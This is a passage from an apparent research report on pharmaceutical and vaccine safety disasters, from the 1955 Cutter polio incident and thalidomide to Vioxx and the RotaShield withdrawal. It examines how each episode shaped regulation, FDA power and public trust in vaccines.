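Published figures for the Cutter incident range from a few dozen victims to 200,000, mostly because they measure different things. Counts of diagnosed cases are the most reliable. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall's *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* listed 204 cases, with 79 in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in their communities. About 60% of these patients had never had the vaccine. A later CDC count reached 260 cases, with 94 in vaccinated people, 126 in their relatives and 40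 in others.

The largest figures are estimates of how many people caught the virus, most of whom would have had mild illness or none. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* says that 120,000 children received live virus and 70,000 of them became mildly ill. A note accompanying the National Archives' *Press Release, Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation* (1955) says that 200,000 people were infected. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 220,000 as the number exposed, rather than infected, including 100,000 household contacts.

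| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Injections of any Cutter vaccine | about 400,000 | Public Health Service and others |
| Children injected with live virus | about 120,000 | *Vaccine Hesitancy* |
| Mild infections in those children | about 70,000 | *Vaccine Hesitancy* |
| Diagnosed cases, including contacts | 204, later 260 | Langmuir and colleagues; *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* |
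| People paralysed, including contacts | 158 to 164 | Langmuir and colleagues; National Archives |
| Deaths, including contacts | 10 or 11 | National Archives; Langmuir and colleagues |

The harm was also very uneven. *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) records no cases among the 34,000 people who received one batch. Two other batches, used for 44,000 school-clinic injections, accounted for 67 of the 204 cases, most of them in Idaho.

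### New rules, and a court ruling

The Public Health Service changed its requirements less than three weeks after the halt. Manufacturers had to sample their vaccine more uniformly and test it more often at two critical points, one of them after bottling. The requirements had previously served only as guides, but the government now made them binding. On 9 June it turned its small vaccine laboratory into a separate Division of Biologics Standards with more staff, and by July it had stationed a scientist at each of the six plants.

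These rules greatly reduced the vaccine supply in the short run. Officials had released enough vaccine for about 10.5 million doses in the fifteen days after licensing, but released enough for only about 1.8 million in the six weeks after the new requirements.

*Time* reported that, after a four-month investigation, the Public Health Service found fault with both Cutter's vaccine and its own safety tests. *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine* (Offit, 2006) describes the first trial, which opened in Oakland in November 1957. The jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay, because a company that sells a vaccine implicitly promises that it is fit to use. A manufacturer could therefore owe damages to anyone its product hurt, even if it had taken reasonable care and followed every government requirement.

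*The Cutter Incident*, a web history hosted by the University of Southern California, says the ruling "opened the floodgates to a wave of litigation". Offit blames it for companies leaving the vaccine business and for later shortages. Treanor (2006) agrees in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, that the case still matters for product liability and the health of the industry. The ruling probably made later lawsuits easier to win, but it can't fully explain why companies left, because the lawsuits that drove them out came mostly in the 1980s, after a television documentary linked the whooping cough vaccine to brain damage. Congress responded in 1986 by moving most claims into a compensation scheme in which claimants don't have to prove negligence.

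The ruling compensated victims, which the new safety rules did not do. It gave companies another reason to be careful, but also a reason to stop making vaccines.

### What parents thought in 1955

In April 1955, as vaccination began, 84% of parents told Gallup that they planned to have their children vaccinated, and 5% said they did not. The blog post *More complicated than I thought, part 2* (2021) breaks down Gallup's May survey by politics. The share planning to vaccinate was 79% among liberals, 60% among conservatives and 67% among parents who did not place themselves politically. The overall figure must therefore have been between 60% and 79%, which is 5 to 24 points lower than in April. Gallup conducted the May survey between the 12th and the 17th, when most vaccination was still on hold and the surgeon general was advising against it, so some of the parents who hesitated were only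 following official advice.

The best evidence on whom people blamed is *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956), a survey by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. NORC interviewed 2,379 adults between June and August 1955 and asked who or what was responsible for the "difficulty and delay" in getting the vaccine to people. About a third blamed someone, about a third did not know, and the rest gave a reason without criticising anyone. Only 9% blamed the federal government, 6% blamed Cutter or a few laboratories, 5% blamed drug manufacturers in general, and 12% blamed an unspecified "they".

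About half of those who blamed the government thought it should have supervised production more strictly, exercised more control or foreseen the problems. Only about 1% of the public thought it had interfered too much. This complicates the idea that blaming a company raises demand for rules while blaming a regulator only lowers trust, since many who blamed this regulator wanted it to do more. But the question was about delay rather than paralysed children, so it may have missed a good deal of anger.

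Fear of the vaccine was limited and fading. Seventeen per cent of parents gave doubts or fears as their reason for not expecting a vaccination that year, and only about half of those seemed to lack faith in the vaccine altogether. More parents (26%) said their child was the wrong age, and another 10% said no vaccine was available. A simple count of vaccinations in 1955 would therefore not distinguish frightened parents from those waiting for supplies. Among parents of children aged 6 to 9, the group first in line, 59% of those interviewed before 17 July had a vaccinated child or expected to have one soon, compared with 72% of those interviewed later. The later interviews included more people from big cities, which may explain part of the increase.

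The press may have helped limit the loss of trust. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021) looked at *New York Times* stories from April to June 1955 and found that they played down the danger. When the California Medical Association reported near-total disapproval of how officials had handled the programme, the newspaper gave the report five sentences. Later coverage presented scientists as fixing politicians' mistakes. Trust might have fallen further if the press had been less deferential, so it is risky to assume that a similar failure would draw as little reaction today.

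Adults were harder to persuade than parents had been. In January 1956, only 45% of white respondents and 65% of black respondents said they intended to get the vaccine. The question seems to have been about the respondents themselves, so these figures should be compared with the 60% who were willing in 1954, not with the 84% of parents. In January 1957, between 73% and 78% of people at each level of education approved of the vaccine without reservation, and at most 2% disapproved. But only 7% of those who had not finished high school had received it, compared with 19% of college graduates. Even among people with no plans to get vaccinated, 73% thought that all young adults should. Most of them seem to have been putting it off, and distrust explains little of the delay.

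Evidence that the vaccine worked also came quickly. Early figures for 6- to 10-year-olds in New York State outside New York City showed 4 paralytic cases per 100,000 vaccinated children, compared with 21 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. Nationally, polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957, which could not have happened if most parents had refused the vaccine.

### Did distrust last in the places that were hit?

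*A Vaccination Scar*, a set of conference slides by Fairley, Jones and Rosé, compares places to try to isolate the effect of Cutter, which national polls cannot separate from everything else that changed after 1955. The researchers count a county or state as exposed if at least one person there caught polio after receiving Cutter vaccine. Luck largely determined which places received the bad batches, so a lasting difference between exposed and unexposed places could be a result of the incident.

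For the later outcomes, they estimate the equation

outcome = α + β × Cutter + γ × population + δ + ε

where Cutter is 1 for an exposed place and 0 for any other, δ allows for differences between periods, and ε is everything left over. The number of interest is β, the gap between exposed and unexposed places of the same population. For deaths between 1968 and 1978 they compare counties within the same state, and the outcome is whether a county recorded at least one death from a disease. For 1996 to 1998 they compare states, and the outcome is whether a state reported at least one case in a given month. The ranges below follow from the standard errors on the slides.

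| Outcome | Gap in exposed places (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps or rubella death under age 5, 1968–78 | +8.6 | −3 to +20 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough or tetanus death under 5, 1968–78 | +2.1 | −5 to +9 |
| Flu death under 5, 1968–78 | +18.9 | +9 to +29 |
| Flu death over 65, 1968–78 | +6.3 | +2 to +11 |
| Measles-type disease, 1996–98 | +18.1 | +3 to +33 |
| Sexually transmitted infection, 1996–98 | +5.0 | −2 to +12 |
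| AIDS, 1996–98 | +2.5 | −7 to +12 |
| Lyme disease, 1996–98 | −8.8 | −24 to +6 |

The last three rows serve as a comparison, because refusing childhood vaccines should have little or no effect on how many people catch AIDS or Lyme disease. If exposed states simply had more illness or better reporting, these diseases should have been more common there too. They were not clearly more common, which supports the idea that vaccination had something to do with the measles result. This check is weak, however, because the ranges are wide and nearly every state reports some sexually transmitted infections every month, so that measure has little room to rise.

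Fairley and colleagues conclude that the Cutter incident may help to explain vaccine hesitancy today. Their flu results are the strongest statistically, but distrust does not easily explain them. American doctors rarely gave flu vaccine to healthy small children in the 1970s, yet the gap for children is three times the gap for the elderly, who were supposed to get it. They find no clear effect for measles or whooping cough, although parents regularly made decisions about those vaccines. Population may partly explain the flu results, because a county with more people is more likely to have had at least one Cutter case and at least one flu death, and a single adjustment for population might not remove that link.

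Deaths are also an indirect measure of trust. Distrust raises them only if it stops people from getting vaccinated, the unvaccinated catch the disease, and some of them die. In a county with 20,000 small children, if distrust lowered measles vaccination by five points, 1,000 more children would be unprotected. Measles kills roughly one patient in a thousand in a rich country, so even if all of them caught it, we would expect only one more death. School vaccination requirements, poverty and the quality of local hospitals could easily hide or imitate such a small effect. Neither the study's null results nor its positive ones therefore show whether trust recovered.

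The slides include one more direct measure, the share of parents who told Gallup in April and May 1955 that they had vaccinated their children or planned to, split by exposure. But the surveys were a month apart, and the second took place during the halt, when parents everywhere had reason to hesitate.

No fuller version of the study seems to have appeared. A separate NBER project, *The Cutter Incident*, has a better design. Its researchers plan to measure polio and measles vaccination directly, and to study places where a child happened to develop polio after receiving an uncontaminated vaccine. Those places had the scare without the contamination, so they could show how much of any lasting damage came from fear alone. The researchers also plan to search more than ten million newspaper pages for changes in how people wrote about medicine and public health. The project's page gives no results.

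### A contaminant that came to light slowly

The Cutter incident became public within days, but another problem with the same vaccine took years to come out. Manufacturers grew the poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, and between 1955 and 1963 some doses contained a monkey virus called simian virus 40 (SV40). Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the new Division of Biologics Standards, found around 1959 that extracts from such cells caused tumours in hamsters. Her superiors discouraged publication and later took her off vaccine work. Other researchers identified the virus in 1960. The next year the government required new vaccine to be free of it but did not recall existing stock. Between 10 and 30 million Americans may have received contaminated doses. In 2002 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the evidence was not good enough to determine whether the vaccine had caused any cancer.

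If quick disclosure protects trust, the SV40 contamination should have damaged it more than the Cutter incident did. *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and patient self-advocacy* says that the two together significantly reduced the share of people accepting polio vaccine, but it gives no figures and does not separate their effects. Other evidence suggests that SV40 did not do more damage. Tens of millions of Americans took the new oral polio vaccine in the early 1960s, soon after SV40 was discovered. In a 1985 survey cited in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, only 3% of respondents named vaccine safety among their top three health risks.

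The comparison between Cutter and SV40 is not a fair test, because SV40 had no identifiable victims. Slow disclosure does seem to have prolonged the controversy, however. Investigators had settled the cause of the Cutter cases by the summer of 1955, while the question of whether SV40 caused cancer was still open four decades later. People who distrust vaccines can still cite SV40 as something officials knew about and kept quiet, and no reassuring study can fully answer that complaint.

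### The effect on each of the four outcomes

The 1955 surveys show little sign of strong public demand for rules, but the government did not need it to act. Regulating antitoxin in 1901 had required a new law from Congress. The law prompted by those earlier deaths made it much easier to respond in 1955, because the Public Health Service could use it to tighten its requirements.

Trust is the hardest outcome to judge, since no survey from the time appears to have measured trust in the Public Health Service before and after the Cutter incident. *Vaccine Hesitancy* claims both that Cutter laid the groundwork for distrust of drug companies and that the fall in polio strengthened acceptance of vaccines in general. Both could be true. The polls of 1955 to 1957 fit a short loss of confidence in one product better than a lasting loss of confidence in vaccines or the officials who oversaw them. Confidence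 probably recovered partly because people were terrified of polio and could soon see the vaccine working. Confidence in a technology without such an obvious benefit might not recover as well.

Uptake fell after the failures of 1901 and 1955. The first fall may have led to many deaths. The second was brief among parents, and shortages make its size uncertain. Adults kept putting off their own vaccinations long after they had stopped worrying about safety.

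The rules survived. American vaccine makers still need a federal licence, and the FDA took over the Division of Biologics Standards in 1972. All six manufacturers publicly backed the stricter requirements in May 1955. They had millions of doses to sell, and parents were unlikely to want the vaccine until someone other than the manufacturers had said it was safe.

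## When did drug disasters strengthen the regulator, and when did they damage it?

In the United States, drug disasters strengthened the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1937 and 1962 and damaged its reputation in 2004. Congress gave the agency more power after all three. The main difference was what the FDA had done before the public learned of the harm.

A regulator looks powerless if it wanted to prevent the harm but lacked the legal authority. It looks like a rescuer if it used its powers to protect people, and complicit if it approved the product, or knew of the danger and did little. These perceptions can be unfair.

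### A poison that was legal to sell

American vaccine makers had needed a licence since 1902, but in 1937 a company could still sell an ordinary medicine without testing whether it was safe. Doctors were using sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections, as a tablet or powder. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that southern customers wanted it as a liquid. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir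 Tragedy, 1937*.

The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Massengill had already asked for the product back by telegram without mentioning that it could kill, so the agency made the company send stronger telegrams. Inspectors searched thousands of order slips, and one found a bottle on a patient's grave. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. If six gallons killed 105 people, then at the same rate the other 234 could have killed about 4,000 more, although newspaper and radio warnings would have saved many of them.

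The FDA had almost no legal basis for seizing Massengill's elixir. It could act only because "elixir" meant a solution containing alcohol, and this one had none. Ballentine points out that the agency could have done nothing if the label had said "solution". The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, called the misbranding charge "technical and trivial" and demanded a law requiring every medicine to be safe before it went on sale. Time's *Fatal Remedy* reported that a federal agent was amazed by Massengill's lack of testing facilities, and that a bill that had failed in Congress would have made the firm liable to prosecution. Readers could therefore blame the company and Congress, and see the FDA as doing its best with a bad law.

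### Did the deaths or the preparation produce the 1938 Act?

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, eight months after the deaths and five years after Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), examine the "tragedy narrative" of such laws, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, follows this narrative and credits the outcry with propelling the bill through Congress.

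The law professor David Cavers, who had helped FDA officials draft the 1933 bill, remembered it differently. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The fight was over how strong it would be. Cavers also thought that most people had never heard of the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries, and Cavers blamed the lack of coverage largely on publishers' fear of losing advertising. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

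Comparing the bill before and after the deaths can help separate the two explanations. The 1933 drafters had kept the existing system, in which the FDA acted against a product once it was on sale, and Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland proposed that no company could sell a new drug until the government had found it "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed this proposal without debate, and a fuller House version became part of the main bill. Cavers believed the tragedy led directly to this provision, and that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills.

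The deaths led Congress to add the bill's most important section and probably hastened the vote, but they did not make Congress generally stricter about the rest of the bill. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which in most cases could do no more than order an advertiser to stop. In June apple growers, who disliked federal limits on pesticide residues, persuaded the House to make the new regulations easier to challenge in court, and the final law kept a weaker form of that change.

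This only partly fits the theory of policy windows, because the most important section was missing from the bill that had been waiting. The idea for that section may already have existed, though. *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's essay in Asterisk about political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, says that officials had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time.

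Officials also helped turn the deaths into a national tragedy. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of Carpenter's book, newspapers at first played the story down as one about black southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease. That changed when the agriculture secretary, whose department included the FDA, distributed photographs of a white six-year-old girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. Reporters also travelled with officials hunting for bottles of the elixir. The 105 deaths might have had much less effect if no agency had been ready to explain them.

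### Thalidomide and the doctor who refused it

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and marketed it as a sedative with no side effects. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA estimates that it caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) records that an American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Under the 1938 Act, the company could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

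Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, kept objecting to the application. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that her husband, also a pharmacologist, called one section of it "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". In February 1961 Kelsey saw a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. That May she reminded the company that it had to prove the drug was safe. Her refusal did not depend on knowing about the birth defects, which became public only in November 1961, when the German company withdrew the drug.

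Kelsey was therefore partly lucky, in that the drug turned out to be far worse than her evidence suggested. But she could insist on proof only because of a rule in the 1938 Act, which Congress adopted when the FDA was powerless. That rule allowed the agency to act as a rescuer 24 years later.

The rescue was also less complete than most people thought. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, thousands of Americans were still taking the drug in the summer of 1962, eight months after the German withdrawal. Richardson-Merrell had given it to doctors as an experimental sample, and the law gave the FDA little control over such trials. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected American births at about 17, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. A journalist could have accurately reported that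 the FDA had let a dangerous drug circulate for months.

On 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz headlined "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing, and his reform bill was in trouble. His subcommittee gave Mintz the story, in what Carpenter, quoted by Asterisk, calls "a carefully timed leak". Mintz recalls in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64* that the story greatly increased recognition of the need for drug regulation. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and the Kefauver-Harris amendments became law on 10 October.

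Their best-known requirement was that companies provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. Hooper and Henderson (2024) point out in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that this was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug was effective and its problem was safety. Doctors now prescribe it, with strict precautions against pregnancy, for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The disaster created an opportunity to pass Kefauver's existing proposal, even though the proposal would not have prevented it.

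The criticism is fair but incomplete. A regulator needs to know a drug's benefits to decide which risks are acceptable. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes an FDA lawyer who said that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia, and adds that a sedative's benefits don't justify deformed babies. The amendments also gave the FDA control over trials in people and generally required patients' consent. These changes did address how thalidomide had reached American women.

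### Britain and West Germany

The number of victims did not determine how strict the new rules were. Thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in West Germany, about 150 times the American number, but West Germany did not adopt stricter rules than the United States. Its 1961 drug law mainly required companies to register their products, and it did not pass a law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976.

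Britain responded sooner but at first relied on companies to cooperate. According to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, it set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs and the "yellow card" system, which doctors use to report side effects. Companies submitted their drugs to the committee voluntarily until the Medicines Act of 1968 came into force in 1971. Cawthon (2023), in *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, links such differences to each country's legal traditions and attitudes to consumer rights.

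The United States also had a bill ready and a regulator that could claim to have stopped the drug, and both probably mattered. Neither Britain nor West Germany had an agency whose approval a company needed before selling a medicine, so no official there could withhold approval as Kelsey had. Having few victims at home may even have helped the FDA, because Americans could see from Europe what they had been spared.

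### How a reputation becomes power

In the Harvard Gazette article *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter called Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event" in building the FDA's reputation with the public. In *Reputation and Power* (2007), he argues that the agency's power comes in large part from its reputation, and that each strengthens the other.

The argument is roughly that the FDA's reputation among patients, politicians, doctors, scientists, drug companies and others lets its officials interpret vague laws broadly without much resistance. A politician who attacks an agency famous for protecting babies risks looking reckless, and a company that will need the agency's approval again prefers to cooperate. If the results seem good, the reputation grows. According to Asterisk, the FDA used this freedom to define the phases of clinical trials and to bring randomised trials into widespread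 use, and many other countries copied its approach.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* lists the four parts into which Carpenter divides a reputation:

- performance, or whether the agency got the decision right
- technical skill, or whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so
- procedure, or whether it followed the accepted rules
- morality, or whether it shows compassion and stays independent of industry

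Kelsey did well on all four: she was right, understood the pharmacology, applied the legal burden of proof, and resisted a company that wanted a quick approval.

Letters from the public suggest why this meant so much in 1962. *Letters to Dr. Kelsey* (Warsh, 2018) notes that Americans were also worried that year about fallout from nuclear tests and the pesticides in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. For many, thalidomide confirmed that unregulated science was dangerous. Demand for rules and trust in the regulator could therefore rise together, unlike in the BSE crisis. However, people who wrote to Kelsey as a heroine may not have been typical of the public.

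Carpenter's argument is hard to test on the years after 1962, because the FDA gained both legal powers and a better reputation from the same episode. Vioxx is a more useful case, since the agency's reputation fell while its legal powers grew.

### Vioxx

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA could not order the company to change the label, and the two negotiated until April 2002 before a warning about the heart appeared. Another trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug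 on 30 September 2004.

The accusation that hurt the FDA most came from David Graham, a senior scientist in its drug safety office. He had led a study of the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study found three times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death at high doses. Senator Chuck Grassley said that officials had "silenced" Graham several weeks before the drug was withdrawn. In *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2004), Grassley said that a Senate hearing in November would consider alleged mismanagement by both the FDA and Merck. At that hearing, Graham called Americans "virtually defenseless" against another Vioxx. The Los Angeles Times' *Early Vioxx Alarms Alleged* (2004) reports testimony that both the FDA and Merck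 had known of possible heart problems before the FDA approved the drug.

According to HealthDay (2004), Graham told the senators that Vioxx might have caused up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes, while FDA officials defended their record. Graham's published study later estimated 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. Such totals come from multiplying an estimated extra risk by the number of people who took the drug, so they depend heavily on assumptions about dose. Disagreement among an agency's scientists is normal and does not prove a cover-up. But most people could not judge the statistics and could easily understand that a safety official was accusing his own agency.

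The FDA lacked power over Vioxx's label, much as it had lacked power over the elixir. It got little sympathy because it had approved the drug, had known about the first trial for four years, and had not campaigned publicly for the powers it lacked the way Campbell had in the 1930s. Critics similarly accused the American aviation regulator of complicity after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The way Congress funded the FDA made the charge more believable. Since 1992 drug companies had paid fees for reviews, and in return the agency had promised to meet deadlines. Vioxx had gone through a six-month priority review. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Carpenter and colleagues of drugs approved just before a deadline. They found that these drugs were up to seven times more likely to need a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, and checked that the drugs had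 not looked riskier to begin with. The FDA disputed the study, and the journal later printed corrected estimates, so we would not rely on the exact figure.

Asterisk reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Vioxx probably explains some of that fall, but the polls were taken four years before its withdrawal and about two years after. Between the polls, the FDA also faced criticism over antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in children, and trust in government fell generally. Asterisk's writer, who joined the FDA in 2008, remembers colleagues still trying to recover from Vioxx, but blames the agency's longer decline mainly on a loss of trust in all kinds of institutions.

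People also became more cautious about similar drugs. Sales of Celebrex, a painkiller of the same type, fell by about half in 2005. Much of this caution may have been sensible, because a trial linked Celebrex to heart problems in December 2004.

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007, with a House vote of 405 to 7. The Act let the FDA order label changes, require companies to study a drug after approval, and restrict how doctors prescribe risky drugs. It also required the agency to build a system for finding side effects in medical records. The law took three years, and might have taken longer if the user fees had not been about to expire. The same Act renewed those fees, the arrangement that had made the FDA look most compromised.

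| | What the FDA had done before the harm became known | How it looked | What the law added | Time until the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Sought a stronger law for four years | Powerless, then effective in the recall | Proof of safety before sale | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Refused approval for over a year | Rescuer | Proof of effectiveness and control of trials | 3 months from the news story |
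| Vioxx | Approved the drug and knew of a possible heart risk | Complicit | Powers over drugs already on sale | 3 years |

The FDA gained power while its reputation was falling, which is surprising if reputation produces power. One explanation is that Congress was giving the agency orders as well as powers. A trusted regulator can often get a company to change a label by asking, but one that has lost its authority may need a statute. Another explanation is that people who blamed the FDA still wanted somebody to check their medicines, and no other body could do it. Many of those who blamed the government over the polio vaccine in 1955 had also wanted it to do more. Three cases from one country over seventy years cannot establish a general law, and Americans trusted their government much more in 1962 than in 2004.

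### Did the rules delay useful drugs?

An official who fears blame has a reason to delay approving a drug, because people harmed by a bad drug can testify in Congress, while those who die because a good drug arrives late usually never know that the delay was the cause. Some economists think that the 1962 amendments caused more deaths than they prevented. Hooper and Henderson argue that myths about thalidomide have led the FDA to obstruct useful drugs for decades.

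The best-known estimate is by the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He predicted about 40 a year, while the actual number was about 16. He valued the missing drugs by what patients had paid for earlier new ones, and found little sign that the law had saved people from buying useless medicines. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

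Critics attacked both halves of the estimate. In 1975 McGuire, Nelson and Spavins objected that sales measure a drug's value only if doctors and patients know whether it works, and Congress had passed the amendments because it thought they often didn't know. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 supports this objection. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective.

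The fall in new drugs had other causes. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that each dollar of American research produced about a sixth as many new drugs in the late 1960s as at the start of the decade, while in Britain it produced about a third as many. The British decline suggests that discovery was getting harder everywhere, and the larger American decline suggests that the amendments made the problem worse. But British regulation was changing in the same years, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the amendments. Peltzman was probably right that they delayed or prevented some useful drugs, but he probably overstated the net loss.

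Economists complained through the 1970s about a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europe first, but the public did not turn against the rules and the FDA's standing changed little. People with AIDS and cancer had far more influence in the 1980s. According to Asterisk, Carpenter attributes this to their attacks on the agency's moral reputation. The people harmed by delay were now identifiable, and they were protesting. The FDA gave dying patients access to experimental drugs and began to approve some treatments on the basis of fewer trials. User fees introduced in 1992 then paid for faster reviews.

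These changes probably helped the rules survive by addressing the strongest complaint against them. According to Asterisk, the drug lag has disappeared, and the FDA has in recent years been the fastest drug reviewer in the world. But the fees and deadlines also made the agency look complicit when Vioxx failed, so the FDA could reduce criticism of its delays only by exposing itself to criticism of this kind.

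More than sixty years after thalidomide, American companies must still prove that a new drug is safe and effective, but the standard of proof has become more flexible. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, despite little evidence that it helped patients.

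## Can withdrawing a product for safety reduce trust?

Withdrawing a product for safety can reduce trust. In the Philippines and Japan, the damage spread to other products or lasted for years, but short pauses in the use of two COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 seem to have hurt mainly those two brands' reputations. Critics accused the FDA of doing too little about Vioxx. In the cases below, someone did act, and far more people heard about the action than were ever in danger from the product.

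People who favour open pauses argue that pausing a product shows the safety system is working. If so, trust in the regulator should hold up or rise after a pause, and people should accept what it recommends next. Critics argue that a pause draws attention to a danger most people would never have heard of and leads them to avoid the product. If the critics are right, uptake should fall, perhaps even for products that nobody has questioned.

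| Case | Risk, or reports at the time | Length of the halt | Uptake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine, US, 1976 | about 1 in 100,000 | permanent | campaign ended |
| RotaShield, US, 1999 | about 1 in 10,000 | permanent | successors widely adopted |
| HPV vaccine, Japan, 2013 | none established | almost 9 years | from 70–80% to under 1%, then 39% |
| Dengvaxia, Philippines, 2017 | about 2 in 1,000 for children who had never had dengue | permanent | other vaccinations fell too |
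| AstraZeneca, Europe, 2021 | 6 reports per million | about a week in most countries | no clear change |
| Johnson & Johnson, US, 2021 | 1 report per million | 10 days | disputed |

### An epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a swine flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole country before winter. President Gerald Ford announced the plan alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine until the government took on their legal liability, and that this made people suspect something was wrong with the vaccine.

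The campaign still vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Its monitoring system then detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the extra risk at one case per 100,000, or about 450 cases in all. That harm would have been small compared with the harm from a pandemic, but swine flu had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Health officials stopped the campaign by press release on 16 December, and four days later an opinion article in the *New York Times* called it a "fiasco". In February a new health secretary dismissed Sencer and restarted flu vaccination for high-risk people with a vaccine against a different strain.

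*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* notes that some people blame the episode for a lasting loss of confidence and less willingness to get vaccinated. It is hard to know how much of this the halt caused, because by December the public had also seen the dispute over liability, three widely reported deaths that turned out to be coincidental, and photographs of President Ford being vaccinated against an epidemic that did not occur. Sencer and Millar regret Ford's prominence and the reliance on press releases. They still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, although Sencer had an interest in defending his own decision.

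The 2009 influenza pandemic suggests that a false alarm can damage trust even when no product is withdrawn. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic, governments ordered millions of vaccine doses, and the disease was much milder than expected. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* describes a "crisis of public trust" in the bodies that managed the response. According to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France*, people in France objected to the vaccination campaign's cost, the alarming official messages and advisers' conflicts of interest, and only 8% of the population got vaccinated.

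### RotaShield and the trials that followed

RotaShield was a vaccine that protected babies against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. It went on sale in the United States in 1998, and by July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Officials suspended vaccination that month, and the manufacturer withdrew the product in October. The extra risk was about one case per 10,000 babies. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* points out that the package insert had already listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

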